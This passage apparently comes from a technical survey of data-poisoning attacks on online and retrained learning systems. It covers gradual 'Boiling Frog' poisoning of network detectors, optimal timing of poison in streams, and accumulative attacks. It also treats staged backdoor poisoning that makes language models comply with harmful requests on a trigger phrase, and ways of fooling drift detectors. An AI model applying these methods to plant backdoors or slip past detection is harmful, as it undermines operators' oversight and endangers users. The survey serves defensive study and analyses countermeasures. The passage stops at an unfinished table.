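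The share of poison in the traffic mattered much more. According to the formula, poison had to make up between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic for the 20 attacks to succeed. To check this, Kloft and Laskov simulated the whole process for one attack, on a Microsoft web server, with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. The attack succeeded at a share of 16% and failed at 14%.

The agreement is close, but it comes from a single attack on a small data set. The attacker also has to turn the ideal point into a real request. Kloft and Laskov did this by joining pieces of existing requests, which made the result long and conspicuous. The protection the threshold gives depends on the site's traffic. Kloft and Laskov point out that supplying 10% of the requests to a busy site could cost more than the break-in is worth, but on a server with a few hundred visits a day, it would take only a few dozen requests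 a day.

*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned points an attacker can expect to need against three other common detection methods, including a one-class relative of the support vector machine, and compares the estimates with counts from standard test data.

### Raising the poison week by week

Real detectors usually retrain in batches, and the region they classify as normal may have a more complicated shape than a ball. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied an example from internet backbones, the high-capacity networks that carry traffic between cities. The attacker wants a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, to cross the network without setting off the provider's detector.

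The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. On Abilene, an American research backbone, four directions captured most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. The detector treats variation along those directions as normal, and raises an alarm if the remaining part of a new set of link measurements is too large.

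An attacker can exploit the method's reliance on variance by adding junk traffic ("chaff" in the study) to the route that the flood will later take. The extra variation turns one of the "normal" directions towards that route. More of the flood then falls into the normal part, and the remainder stays below the alarm threshold. This attack rotates a set of directions, whereas the earlier one moved a centre, but both rely on the model accepting the attacker's data as normal.

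Rubinstein and colleagues first tested poisoning within a single week. They trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic from 2004 and tested it on the next, inserting a simulated flood on each of 144 routes in each of 2,016 five-minute intervals. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. They then compared attackers with different knowledge:

- An attacker who saw only the traffic entering the network on their own link added chaff when that traffic was already heavy. An average increase of 10% in traffic on the affected links raised the missed floods to 28%.
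- An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, reached 38% with the same increase and over 90% with an increase of about 30%. The researchers call this knowledge unrealistic and include it to find the limits of the method.

Even a 28% chance of escaping detection matters, because the attacker can try again five minutes later. An attacker who added chaff at random, with no knowledge of the traffic, did worse than either of these. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier summary by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), adds that increasing the number of directions the detector treats as normal was not a useful defence.

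A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, so the researchers also tested a slower version. They named it the Boiling Frog attack after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water getting hotter. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out whatever its current version flagged as anomalous. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Any chaff that this week's detector doesn't flag becomes training data for next week's detector, which then lets more chaff through.

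The study tested poisoning that raised average traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. At 5%, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks of poisoning, and at 15% it missed more than 70%. The detector's filtering did little to stop this, rejecting only about 5% of the chaff each week at the three slower rates. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the accumulated poison had reduced the rejection rate to the same level.

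Going slowly saved the attacker little traffic in total. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to nearly 16%, while a one-week attack needed about 18% to make the detector miss half the floods. The advantage of going slowly is that it avoids a large jump in any single week.

The researchers tested the slow attack on simulated traffic, which they fitted to one real week and kept statistically stable from week to week. They had six months of real data, but it changed so much that the PCA detector didn't work consistently even without an attacker. They argue that failure under stable conditions is the stronger finding, since real drift makes poisoning harder to recognise. That is a reasonable argument that the detector is weak, but the exact evasion rates come from the simulation and may not hold on a live network.

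Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) use the same idea in *The Frog-Boiling Attack* to argue that anomaly detection is a limited defence for network coordinate systems. These systems estimate the delay between computers by giving each one a position on a virtual map.

### What a robust estimator changes

Variance is easy to poison because a few extreme values can make it as large as the attacker likes. The median is much harder to move. If an attacker controls 5% of the values and makes them enormous, the median rises only to about the 53rd percentile of the honest values. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the fraction of the data an attacker must control to move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is essentially zero for the mean and the variance, and one half for the median.

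Rubinstein and colleagues built their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, on this property. It finds the directions with the largest median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their median) instead of the largest variance. It also sets the alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution does.

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared the PCA detector with ANTIDOTE under one-week poisoning. On clean data they performed about equally well, so ANTIDOTE lost little accuracy there in exchange for its protection. When the attacker who sees only one link added 10% chaff, the PCA detector's tradeoff between missed floods and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly.

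However, a high breakdown point guarantees only that a minority of the data can't push the estimate arbitrarily far. An attacker who wants one flood to pass may need only a small shift. The web attacks, for example, lay less than a fifth of a radius outside the boundary.

### What carries over to neural networks

The running centre is updated by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the error on the current examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. The update c + (x − c)/n is one such step, where the error is half the squared distance between x and c and the learning rate is 1/n. A detector that keeps all its data has a learning rate that shrinks as data accumulate.

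A network that keeps learning from new data at a constant rate therefore resembles the forgetful detector. If the operator limits every gradient to a length of at most G and the learning rate is η, i attack steps can move the parameters by at most iηG. This bound is linear in i, as before, but the attacker may not be able to reach it, because the steps may not all point the same way. For a network, the timing of the steps also matters.

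The distance a model has shifted is much less informative for a network than for the centroid detector. An operator can use a shift of 0.05r in the detector to work out how far the boundary has moved and which inputs can now pass. No such rule links the movement of a network's parameters to its mistakes. In the fish and dog experiment, for example, one poisoned image changed the classification of the target and barely affected the rest.

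The limit of rν/(1 − ν) carries over even less well, because it depends on honest data counteracting the poisoned data. In the centroid model, every honest point counteracts the poisoned ones because all the points share one centre. Honest data counteracts a backdoor much less, because honest images lack the trigger, and training on more of them does little to make the network unlearn the backdoor. An operator therefore can't assume that if 5% of the data is poisoned, the damage will be proportionally small.

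Kloft and Laskov show that their bounds also apply to transformed data, as long as the transformation stays the same. The bounds therefore hold for a hybrid system that uses a fixed network to turn each input into a list of numbers, then judges whether the input is normal by its distance from a running centre. The attacker still has to find a real input that produces the numbers they want, which may be difficult, so the bounds tend to overestimate how far they can shift the centre. If the operator also retrains the network, the coordinates change, and distances measured before and after retraining are no longer comparable.

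Experiments don't suggest that neural detectors are always easier to poison than older methods. In *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination*, an autoencoder outperformed a generic PCA detector. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, and a poor reconstruction signals an anomaly. But PCA is easy to poison, as the Abilene results show, and the test doesn't establish a limit on what a patient attacker could achieve.

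## When in the stream an attacker strikes

An attacker who can corrupt only a few examples has to decide when to send them. Timing hardly matters if the operator collects all the data first and then trains a simple model until it fits the data as well as it can. A support vector machine, for instance, ends up with the same boundary whatever order its examples arrived in. Order matters for a model that learns from one example at a time, because each example changes the model once and every later one then changes the updated model.

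### How an example's position affects its influence

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, worked this out for online gradient descent. Their learner is a linear classifier, which has a list of weights w and labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of w · x. When example (x_t, y_t) arrives, the learner makes one update:

w_(t+1) = w_t − η_t [∇ℓ(w_t, x_t, y_t) + λw_t]

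Here ℓ is the loss on the newest example and η_t is the learning rate. The term λw_t comes from a regulariser, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

Suppose the attacker slightly alters x_i. This changes w_(i+1) directly, w_(i+2) through w_(i+1), and so on up to the final model w_T. If F measures the damage the attacker wants, the chain rule gives

∂F(w_T)/∂x_i = ∂F/∂w_T · ∂w_T/∂w_(T−1) ⋯ ∂w_(i+2)/∂w_(i+1) · ∂w_(i+1)/∂x_i

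The last factor is the example's immediate effect, which is proportional to η_i. Each middle factor gives the part of an earlier change that survives one later update. For logistic regression, the method Wang and Chaudhuri attacked, that factor is

∂w_(s+1)/∂w_s = (1 − λη_s) I − η_s p_s(1 − p_s) x_s x_sᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and p_s is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. (The paper's appendix has 2λη_s, but the regulariser it states gives λη_s.) The first term shrinks an earlier change equally in all directions. The second shrinks it further in the direction of the newest example, so later data erase a change fastest where they resemble it.

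If each training step preserves 99% of the effect of earlier examples, an example's effect falls to 37% of its initial size after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and to 2% after 400. With a constant learning rate, an attacker who wants the model to fail on a certain date should therefore strike just before it. A falling learning rate favors striking earlier, because early examples have a larger immediate effect and later steps erase less of it.

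### Damaging the last model or all of them

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two attacker goals. In the semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the classifier at the end of the stream, w_T, and maximises f(w_T), where f could be the error rate. This setting applies when an operator trains on a stream and then deploys the result. In the fully-online setting, the model is in use while it learns, as with a tool that predicts stock prices, and the attacker maximises the sum of f(w_t) over all T steps.

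In the fully-online setting, poison does more total damage the earlier it arrives, because it affects more models. If each update retains 99% of an example's effect, the first of 400 examples has a total effect across all later models of about 98 times its initial effect. The total is about 87 times for an example halfway through and 10 times for one with only ten models left.

The attacker in this study knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and also knows the learning algorithm and any defences. They can change up to K examples, but the learner forces every feature into the range from −1 to 1, so a single enormous value can't dominate. There are more than 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 40 positions out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri tried three shortcuts:

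- **Incremental attack.** The attacker calculates the gradient for every example, changes the one with the largest gradient by a small step, and repeats until K different examples have changed.
- **Interval attack.** The attacker optimises K consecutive examples at many different places in the stream and keeps the most damaging run.
- **Teach-and-Reinforce attack.** The attacker spends a fraction α of the K changes on the very first examples and spaces the rest evenly over the remaining stream. Wang and Chaudhuri tried values of α from 0 to 0.75.

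They tested these on streams of 400 examples from four datasets: artificial points from two Gaussian clouds, handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, sandals and boots from Fashion-MNIST, and emails from Spambase. The learner started from a classifier already trained on separate data and scored above 90% on each clean stream.

The best online attack did more damage than two simpler attacks, one that inserted poison made by Biggio and colleagues' method for support vector machines at random positions and one that only flipped labels. The online attacks were highly effective on every dataset except the Gaussian clouds. For this learner, flipping a label has the same effect as reversing the sign of every feature, so an online attacker could already do the equivalent of label flipping. The online attacker gained by searching for better feature values and positions.

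### Which positions were worth attacking

Incremental and Interval were generally the strongest attacks in the semi-online setting, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the strongest in the fully-online one. The table shows where the first two attacks concentrated their changes. Its second column is calculated from the study's settings for the image data, with λ at 0.4. The calculation combines the learning rate with the regulariser's uniform shrinkage but omits the shrinkage that depends on the data.

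| Learning rate | Effect of example 1 on the final model, relative to example 400 | Positions attacked, semi-online | Positions attacked, fully-online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.005 | 0.45 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay, 0.1/√t | 4.4 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay, 0.25/t | 228 | Start | Start |

The calculation agrees with the semi-online results for the constant and fast-decaying rates, but for slow decay it wrongly predicts attacks at the start of the stream. This is probably because it omits the data-dependent shrinkage. Later images resemble earlier ones, so training on them erases more of an early change than the regulariser alone would.

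All three attacks did the most damage when the learning rate decayed fast. Wang and Chaudhuri attribute this to the classifier's heavy dependence on a few initial points. The calculation supports this, but it also shows that decay gives early points more weight only when the learning rate falls faster than later updates shrink the contribution of earlier examples. If the rate had been ten times as large, at 2.5/t, the larger steps and the greater shrinkage would have cancelled exactly, and all 400 examples would have had equal weight, as in an ordinary mean.

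This also explains why the result differs from the one for the centroid detector, which was hardest to shift over long distances when it kept all its data and its learning rate shrank. That detector had already learned from honest points before the attack began. A shrinking learning rate makes a model harder to poison late in the stream but easier to poison at the start.

Wang and Chaudhuri also found the fully-online setting harder to attack, partly because an attacker who is judged on every model must also damage those produced before much poison has arrived. As a defence, they suggest averaging the weights from the second half of the stream so far, so that no classifier depends heavily on a few examples, but they left testing this to future work.

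### Planning without seeing the future

Few real attackers know what data will arrive tomorrow. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore studied one who doesn't. Their attacker knows the learner's update rule, its starting model and all the data so far. At each step an honest example z_t arrives, and the attacker replaces it with a_t before the learner sees it. The cost of the step is

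g_t = κN(θ_t) + C(z_t, a_t)

where N measures how far the model θ_t is from what the attacker wants, C is the price of altering the example, and κ sets the balance between them. The attacker tries to minimise the expected sum of γᵗg_t, where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later costs count for less.

The attacker's task is an optimal control problem in which the state is the current model together with the incoming example, and the control is the altered example. The attacker can't calculate the expected cost without knowing the distribution of future data, so they estimate that distribution from past data and use model predictive control. They sample a sequence of future examples from the estimated distribution, plan the best series of changes to it, make only the first change, and plan again when the next real example arrives.

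In a small test, Zhang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm that should have moved its two centres to −1 and +1. The attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total loss was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker, who minimised only the current step's loss. An attacker who planned ahead reduced it to 1,265, almost as low as the 1,256 reached by one who knew the whole stream in advance. An attacker who learned a fixed strategy beforehand by reinforcement learning (trial and error) on simulated data reached 1,267. This last method doesn't need a formula for the learner's update rule.

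The planner did better by accepting high penalties early, making large changes until the centres were near their targets and then only small ones to hold them there. The greedy attacker never made the large early changes, because one example moves the model very little and a large change is penalised immediately. The greedy attack had been the best plan against the centroid detector, but there a larger step carried no extra penalty as long as the detector accepted it.

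The pattern held on ten real datasets. The planner matched the clairvoyant on all seven where it could plan 80 steps ahead, and did less well on the three where limited computing time allowed only 20. The greedy attack was barely better than no attack on all ten.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by not knowing the true distribution. If the attacker's estimate differs from it by ε, the extra cost is at most γC_max ε/(1 − γ)², where C_max is the largest possible cost of one step. This guarantee is weak in practice, because with their γ of 0.99 it is useful only when ε is below about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2. The experiments are better evidence that the attacker loses little by not knowing the future.

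However, the attacker can also alter every example, a poison share of 100%, and observe the model after each update. Planning a 300-example attack on models with at most 30 features per example took up to 24 hours of computing.

### Preparing a model for one harmful batch

An attack that lowers accuracy gradually gives the operator time to notice and stop training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that leaves accuracy almost unchanged until a single update ruins the model.

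Let V be a set of validation examples, B the next training batch and β the learning rate. One update on B changes the validation loss by approximately

−β ∇L(V) · ∇L(B)

In normal training the two gradients point in similar directions, so learning from B also improves the model on V. The attacker tries to prepare the model so that they point in opposite directions and learning from B makes it worse on V. During this preparation, which Pang and colleagues call the accumulative phase, each poisoned batch has to push the model towards a state in which B is harmful, while keeping its gradient close to that of the clean batch to preserve accuracy. B itself can be an ordinary clean batch. Pang and colleagues call it the trigger batch, but it is unrelated to a backdoor's trigger, since it damages the model during training and the damage then affects ordinary inputs.

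The best-known result comes from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After 20,000 clean updates and 1,000 poisoned ones, the classifier still had 82.09% accuracy. One update on a clean batch then reduced it to 27.66%. Without the 1,000 poisoned updates beforehand, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

These figures are for simulated federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send a server numerical updates instead of their data. The attacker altered the updates directly, which gives far more freedom than altering photographs. When Pang and colleagues allowed only small changes to the training images, the largest average drop in their main comparison was about 12 points, from 81% to 69%. That drop also required raising a setting of the learner's optimiser during the attack, which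 someone who only supplies images can't do. Without that change, the largest drop was 11 points, compared with 3 for a poisoned batch alone.

In a stream, the share of poisoned data within the memory window is more informative than the share over the model's whole history. Pang and colleagues calculate the poison share as 4.76%, because the poisoned phase lasted 2 passes through the data after 40 clean ones, but the attacker controlled every example in those last 1,000 batches. In a separate test, an attacker who controlled only 10% of each batch caused a drop of about 6 points.

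Limiting the size of each update reduces the damage. In the federated test, lowering the maximum length from 10 to 1 left the model with 69.54% accuracy after the harmful batch instead of 27.66%, though tight limits also slow learning from honest updates. The limit has to apply to each device separately. If the server limits only the sum of the updates, one device can send an update large enough to cancel the others and determine the direction of the result.

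The attacker also needs to know the model's exact state throughout, and in the federated case its random seeds. An operator who tests every update before using it would see accuracy fall from 82% to 28% and could discard the update. But going back one step wouldn't be enough, because the attacker has already prepared that version of the model for the attack. A follow-up, *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), looks for signs of the attack in how the model behaves during training.

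### Timing in language-model training

Language models often see each training example only once, so position can matter for them too. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the same product of later steps to estimate how removing an example at one point in training would change the final model. For Pythia-410M, a small language model, average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. The formula also shows that an example loses influence when similar ones follow it and keeps more when it remains unusual. This suggests that rare poisoned content could keep its influence longer than an average example, but the paper measured the influence of ordinary text on general performance.

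In experiments with actual poison, later positions have worked better. In the fine-tuning tests of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a backdoor was mostly ineffective if all the poison came at the beginning, because clean training afterwards reduced its success to near zero. Poison at the end worked well once there were about 100 examples, and spreading it evenly worked best. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that during pre-training, the long first stage on general text, a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed.

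An attacker can also divide poison between stages. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on example answers, then trained them on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. The poison was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a fixed phrase. Poisoning only the first stage had almost no effect after a clean second stage. In the smallest model, an attacker who poisoned only the second stage had to poison 2% of the pairs for complete success. If the attacker also poisoned about 22 of the 24,500 examples in the first stage, poisoning 1% of the pairs or less was enough for nearly complete success.

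A second version of the pipeline trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then uses its scores to train the language model. Here neither attack achieved much alone, even with 5% of the pairs poisoned, but the two together succeeded. An operator who tests each stage for poisoning separately could therefore conclude that both are safe.

### What recent attackers can do without

Wang and Chaudhuri defend the all-knowing attacker on the ground that secrecy is a poor defence and that outsiders can often work out a system's parameters. More recent studies have removed parts of that knowledge:

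- **The model's current state.** *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers models that adjust themselves to users' inputs while in service. The attacker can see neither the live parameters nor other users' queries.
- **The private training data.** In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), the attacker builds a substitute detector from public files and creates malware that it classifies as harmless. The real detector may then take in these files as training data. The attacker still needs to describe files by nearly the same features as the defender.
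- **Past and future data.** The attacker in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), who poisons one of a series of separate tasks, has neither these nor the trained model.

Sanderson and colleagues' attacker inserts a fixed phrase into randomly chosen examples and doesn't need to calculate gradients or observe the model. The threat model also includes two attackers who don't know about each other. Dividing poison between stages is a much less precise way to time an attack than choosing the best batch, but it only requires access to both datasets.

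The precisely timed attacks have not dropped their assumptions to the same extent. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work doesn't need to know future data but must still see the model. Pang and colleagues' attack requires access to the model's state and, for its largest effect, control over the model's updates. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still lists online and accumulative poisoning as topics for future research.

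Researchers who want to prove a limit on the damage have a reason to assume a strong attacker, because a limit that holds against that attacker also holds against any who know less. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who sees every past state of the model and adapts to it, but limits the attacker's access to the data. The attacker controls each new example only with a fixed probability, so they can choose what to send but can't take over a whole run of batches at the best moment.

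## Telling an attack from an honest change in the data

An attacker who shifts a model in small steps, or attacks at a well-chosen moment, relies on the operator to update the model as the data changes. The obvious precaution is to update it only for honest changes. Research on concept drift offers tools for detecting change, but most were designed for data streams without an attacker.

### Kinds of drift

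The joint distribution of inputs and labels is P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), and either factor can change. In real drift, P(y|x) changes, so the correct label for a given input changes. In virtual drift, only P(x) changes, so the operator receives a different mix of inputs but the correct label for each stays the same.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a news reader who is looking for a flat, so articles on houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the writing style, the articles look different but the same ones remain relevant. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on houses stop being relevant, so a model trained on the old labels is now wrong. As *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection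 Methods* (2026) notes, an operator typically needs labelled data to detect this second change, because the articles may look the same as before.

Drift also varies in speed. It is sudden when a factory replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, and incremental when the old sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate for a while, as when a reader with a new interest still keeps returning to articles about houses. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern comes back, as happens with fashions. A single odd reading is an outlier, and the model doesn't need to adapt to it.

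An attacker can imitate any of these patterns. A burst of poisoned mail resembles sudden drift, and the Boiling Frog attack, which added a little more junk traffic each week, resembles incremental drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) points out that the intermediate stages of incremental drift may not be statistically significant, which makes small steps attractive to an attacker.

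### How a drift detector works

A drift detector monitors a stream and signals when the data have changed enough to justify a new model. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced one of the simplest and most popular, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It needs only a record of which predictions turned out to be right:

1. The current model predicts the label of each new example, and the operator then learns the true label.
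2. After i examples, DDM calculates the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
3. It stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. If the data don't change, the error rate should fall or stay level as the model learns.
4. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, DDM gives a warning and starts saving examples.
5. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3s_min, DDM declares a drift. The operator discards the old model and trains a new one on the examples saved since the warning. If the error rate falls again before reaching this level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

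DDM works well on honest data. In one test, the rule for labelling points reversed partway through the stream. A neural network that kept learning without DDM finished with an error rate of 48.9%, compared with 1.9% with DDM. In another test, a decision tree predicted whether electricity prices in New South Wales would be above or below their recent average. When trained on more than two years of records, it got 18.7% of its predictions for the last day wrong. DDM selected only the latest 3,836 of about 45,000 records for training, which reduced the error to 10.4%. This matched the best result the researchers found by trying many training periods.

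Discarding old data also makes a false alarm more harmful. Suppose a filter has processed 1,000 messages with an error rate of 10%, its lowest so far, and an attacker then sends a run of messages that it misclassifies. By DDM's formulas, the 11th error triggers the warning and the 21st triggers the drift signal. The new filter is then trained on the 11 messages from the warning onward, all of them from the attacker. An operator would probably insist on a larger training set, but a weaker form of the problem remains if the attacker supplies only 10% of the new mail, all of it misclassified, and the error rate on other mail stays the same. On average, the warning then comes after about 120 new messages and the drift signal after about 275. By that point the attacker has supplied roughly 2% of all the mail but 10% of the new training set, because the operator discards everything from before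 the warning.

DDM can't distinguish an attack from an honest change in the data because its only input is a sequence of right and wrong predictions. ADWIN, another common detector, keeps a window of recent results and adjusts the window's length automatically. It signals drift if the averages of the older and newer parts of the window differ by more than a threshold. It can't identify the cause of the drift either, because it measures only how much the results have changed.

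### Injected examples and injected concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, studied attackers who use false data to simulate a drift or interfere with a real one. They call such data adversarial concept drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses the term differently, for changes that attackers cause by evading a deployed classifier.

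Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two forms of poisoning. In an instance-based attack, the attacker injects individual corrupted examples, such as ones with flipped labels. At low rates, these are unlikely to trigger a drift signal and an outlier filter may catch some of them, but they can slow or exaggerate the response to a real drift. In a concept-based attack, the poisoned examples form a coherent group with a consistent relation between inputs and labels. They look like a real new pattern, so methods that search for isolated outliers miss them. To construct such a group, the attacker needs to know much more about the real data.

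Poisoning can do damage in three ways. An attack while the data is stable can cause a false adaptation, in which the operator replaces a good model and loses accuracy and computing time. An attack during a real drift can impair the adaptation by contradicting the honest examples. An attack can also waste labelling effort when the operator can label only some of the data and chooses the examples that seem most informative. Poisoned examples seem informative because they are new, so they use up the labelling budget even if the annotator recognises every one as false.

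### A detector designed to ignore false drift

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its inputs. It processes the stream in batches of 25 to 100 examples and measures how badly the network reconstructs each batch. A statistical test then checks whether the trend in this error up to one batch helps predict the trend at the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

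Two additions are meant to keep the detector from learning from poisoned data. One limits how much examples with unusually large errors can change the detector in each update. The other adds a model of noise to the network, with switches that turn off inputs that appear corrupted. The limit on updates helped more against individually poisoned examples, and the noise model helped more against injected concepts. With neither addition, the detector was only slightly better than existing ones.

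The tests used 12 streams, six of them artificial, with 1 million to 9.6 million examples each. For instance-based attacks, Korycki and Krawczyk changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. For concept-based attacks, they injected 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. The new detector ranked first among six on every stream under both attacks, and stayed first when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. The injected concepts did more damage than the random labels, although even 100 of them make up at most about 2.5% of a stream. According to the study, these concepts eventually made every conventional detector perform worse than guessing.

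The size of the advantage is less clear, because the reported robustness scores don't match the study's own definition. The study defines the score as a loss of accuracy, so lower values should be better, but it ranks the highest score as best. The reported scores also go up to 0.95, although the formula as printed can't exceed 0.2 with five levels of attack.

The attacks were also fairly easy to separate from real drift, because random label changes are closer to noise than to a planned attack, and the injected concepts weren't designed to get past the new detector. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more common as the stream goes on, while attacks come periodically and make up little of the data. That is reasonable for a short attack, but it doesn't fit an attacker who sends the same false concept every week for a year.

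### Attacks on drift detectors since 2024

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove which drifts a detector misses when it compares two windows of data. Their main result assumes unlimited data and therefore no sampling error. If the detector always compares the latest period of length l with the period of the same length before it, it misses a drift exactly when the distribution repeats every l. For example, a detector with one-week windows gives no signal if an attacker sends the same mail every Monday, because each window contains one Monday. The attacker has to start before the monitoring does, because otherwise the first poisoned week would differ from the last clean one.

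On artificial streams of 1,000 points, the detectors missed the changes that the theory predicted they would miss, with one exception. Combining detectors with different windows leaves fewer of these blind spots. The blind spots can also be useful. In a water network, a detector with a one-day window raised alarms at weekends, when demand changes, while one with a one-week window did not react to the weekly cycle and mainly detected a leak.

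*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) attacks a malware classifier together with its drift detector. The operator retrains on the files that the detector ranks as most drifted, some of which come from platforms where anyone can upload. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs, which the operator correctly labels as harmless, and later adds the same trigger to malware. The attacker knows 10% of the original training files and, in one of the study's two datasets, can change only 17 of the 2,381 features that describe each file.

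In that dataset, adding 100 poisoned files to more than 22,000 clean ones made the classifier accept all malware with the trigger, if the attacker designed the trigger on the right kind of substitute model. Getting past the drift detector as well was less straightforward, and more poison sometimes made it harder. One detector, CADE, uses an autoencoder and measures how far each file lies from the centre of its class. To reconstruct many similar poisoned files accurately, the autoencoder has to spread them out, which can push files with the trigger away from the harmless centre. In a small autoencoder, their average distance from that centre doubled when the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. In a larger one it fell slightly, so an operator can't rely on the effect.

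To isolate the effect of poisoning, Yang and colleagues assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how often the selection rule would pick poisoned files if real drifted files were also available. The rule is still a risk because it favours unfamiliar files, and an attacker can make a file unfamiliar on purpose.

Counting drift signals doesn't reveal an attack reliably either. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared detectors on data from networks of connected devices. EDDM, a variant of DDM that measures the distance between errors, gave more signals than DDM or ADWIN, but the number varied widely with the classifier, the type of poisoning and the poison rate.

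### The argument that retraining adds exposure

These results suggest a more general argument, which has four premises:

1. The world changes, so a model trained once decays.
2. To follow the changes, a model must keep giving substantial weight to recent data.
3. Some of the recent data come from people who gain from the model's errors.
4. The stream alone can't separate an injected concept from an honest one.

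Therefore an attacker who keeps supplying data keeps some influence over the model. The fourth premise is the least obvious, and a thought experiment helps make it precise.

A university that retrains its spam filter every week could receive the same messages from an honest sender or an attacker. In the first case, a new foundation begins to email students about grants. Its messages make up 2% of the mail, congratulate the student and ask for a reply by a deadline. Students read them and label them "ham" (not spam). In the second case, the foundation doesn't exist, and a fraudster sends the same messages at the same times, with the same headers and harmless links. Students again label them "ham", so the filter gets the same training data in both cases. Once it has learned to trust this kind of mail, the fraudster will replace the links with ones that lead to a page for stealing passwords.

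On the day of retraining, the university has identical data in both worlds. It should learn from the grant messages in the first world and leave them out in the second. Any method that uses only the stream must leave them out with the same probability q in both. The method is therefore wrong with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second. These add up to 1, and neither better statistics nor a larger model can reduce the total.

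A real fraudster will make small mistakes. Let δ be the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any possible outcome of the stream. By a standard result in statistics, the two error probabilities sum to at least 1 − δ. For n independent messages, δ is at most n times the difference for a single message. If that difference is 0.0001, δ is at most 0.1 for a batch of 1,000 messages, and the error probabilities still sum to at least 0.9. The university could eventually detect the fraudster from a longer record, if it can wait for one.

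The university can use information from outside the stream to tell the two cases apart. It could look up the foundation in a public register and phone it, or ask students a few months later whether anyone received a grant. These checks provide evidence about who sent the messages and why, which the messages alone can't prove. But they take time, and if the messages are honest, the filter may keep blocking honest mail in the meantime. The university could also deliver the messages but keep them out of the training data until it has an answer.

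### How well the premises hold up

Not every task needs retraining to keep up with changes in its data. Gama, Medas and colleagues also ran DDM on census data collected at a single point in time, and it never signalled a drift. Virtual drift, in which only the inputs change, may not require a new model if the old one still labels the new inputs correctly. But the need to retrain is strong in security, where attackers cause much of the change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in network attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, and notes that malware classifiers degrade rapidly as attackers change their techniques. One group of attackers can therefore force a retraining by evading the model, and another group can poison the data used for it.

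An operator can counter the second premise by averaging over a longer period, so that recent data count for less. The table shows how much this helps if the attacker supplies 5% of the stream. The first two rows use the centroid detector's rule for forgetting old data, with a memory window of n. The last row starts with 10,000 honest examples and weights all examples equally.

| Memory | Attacker's weight after 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | 500 honest examples after the attack stops |
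|---|---|---|---|
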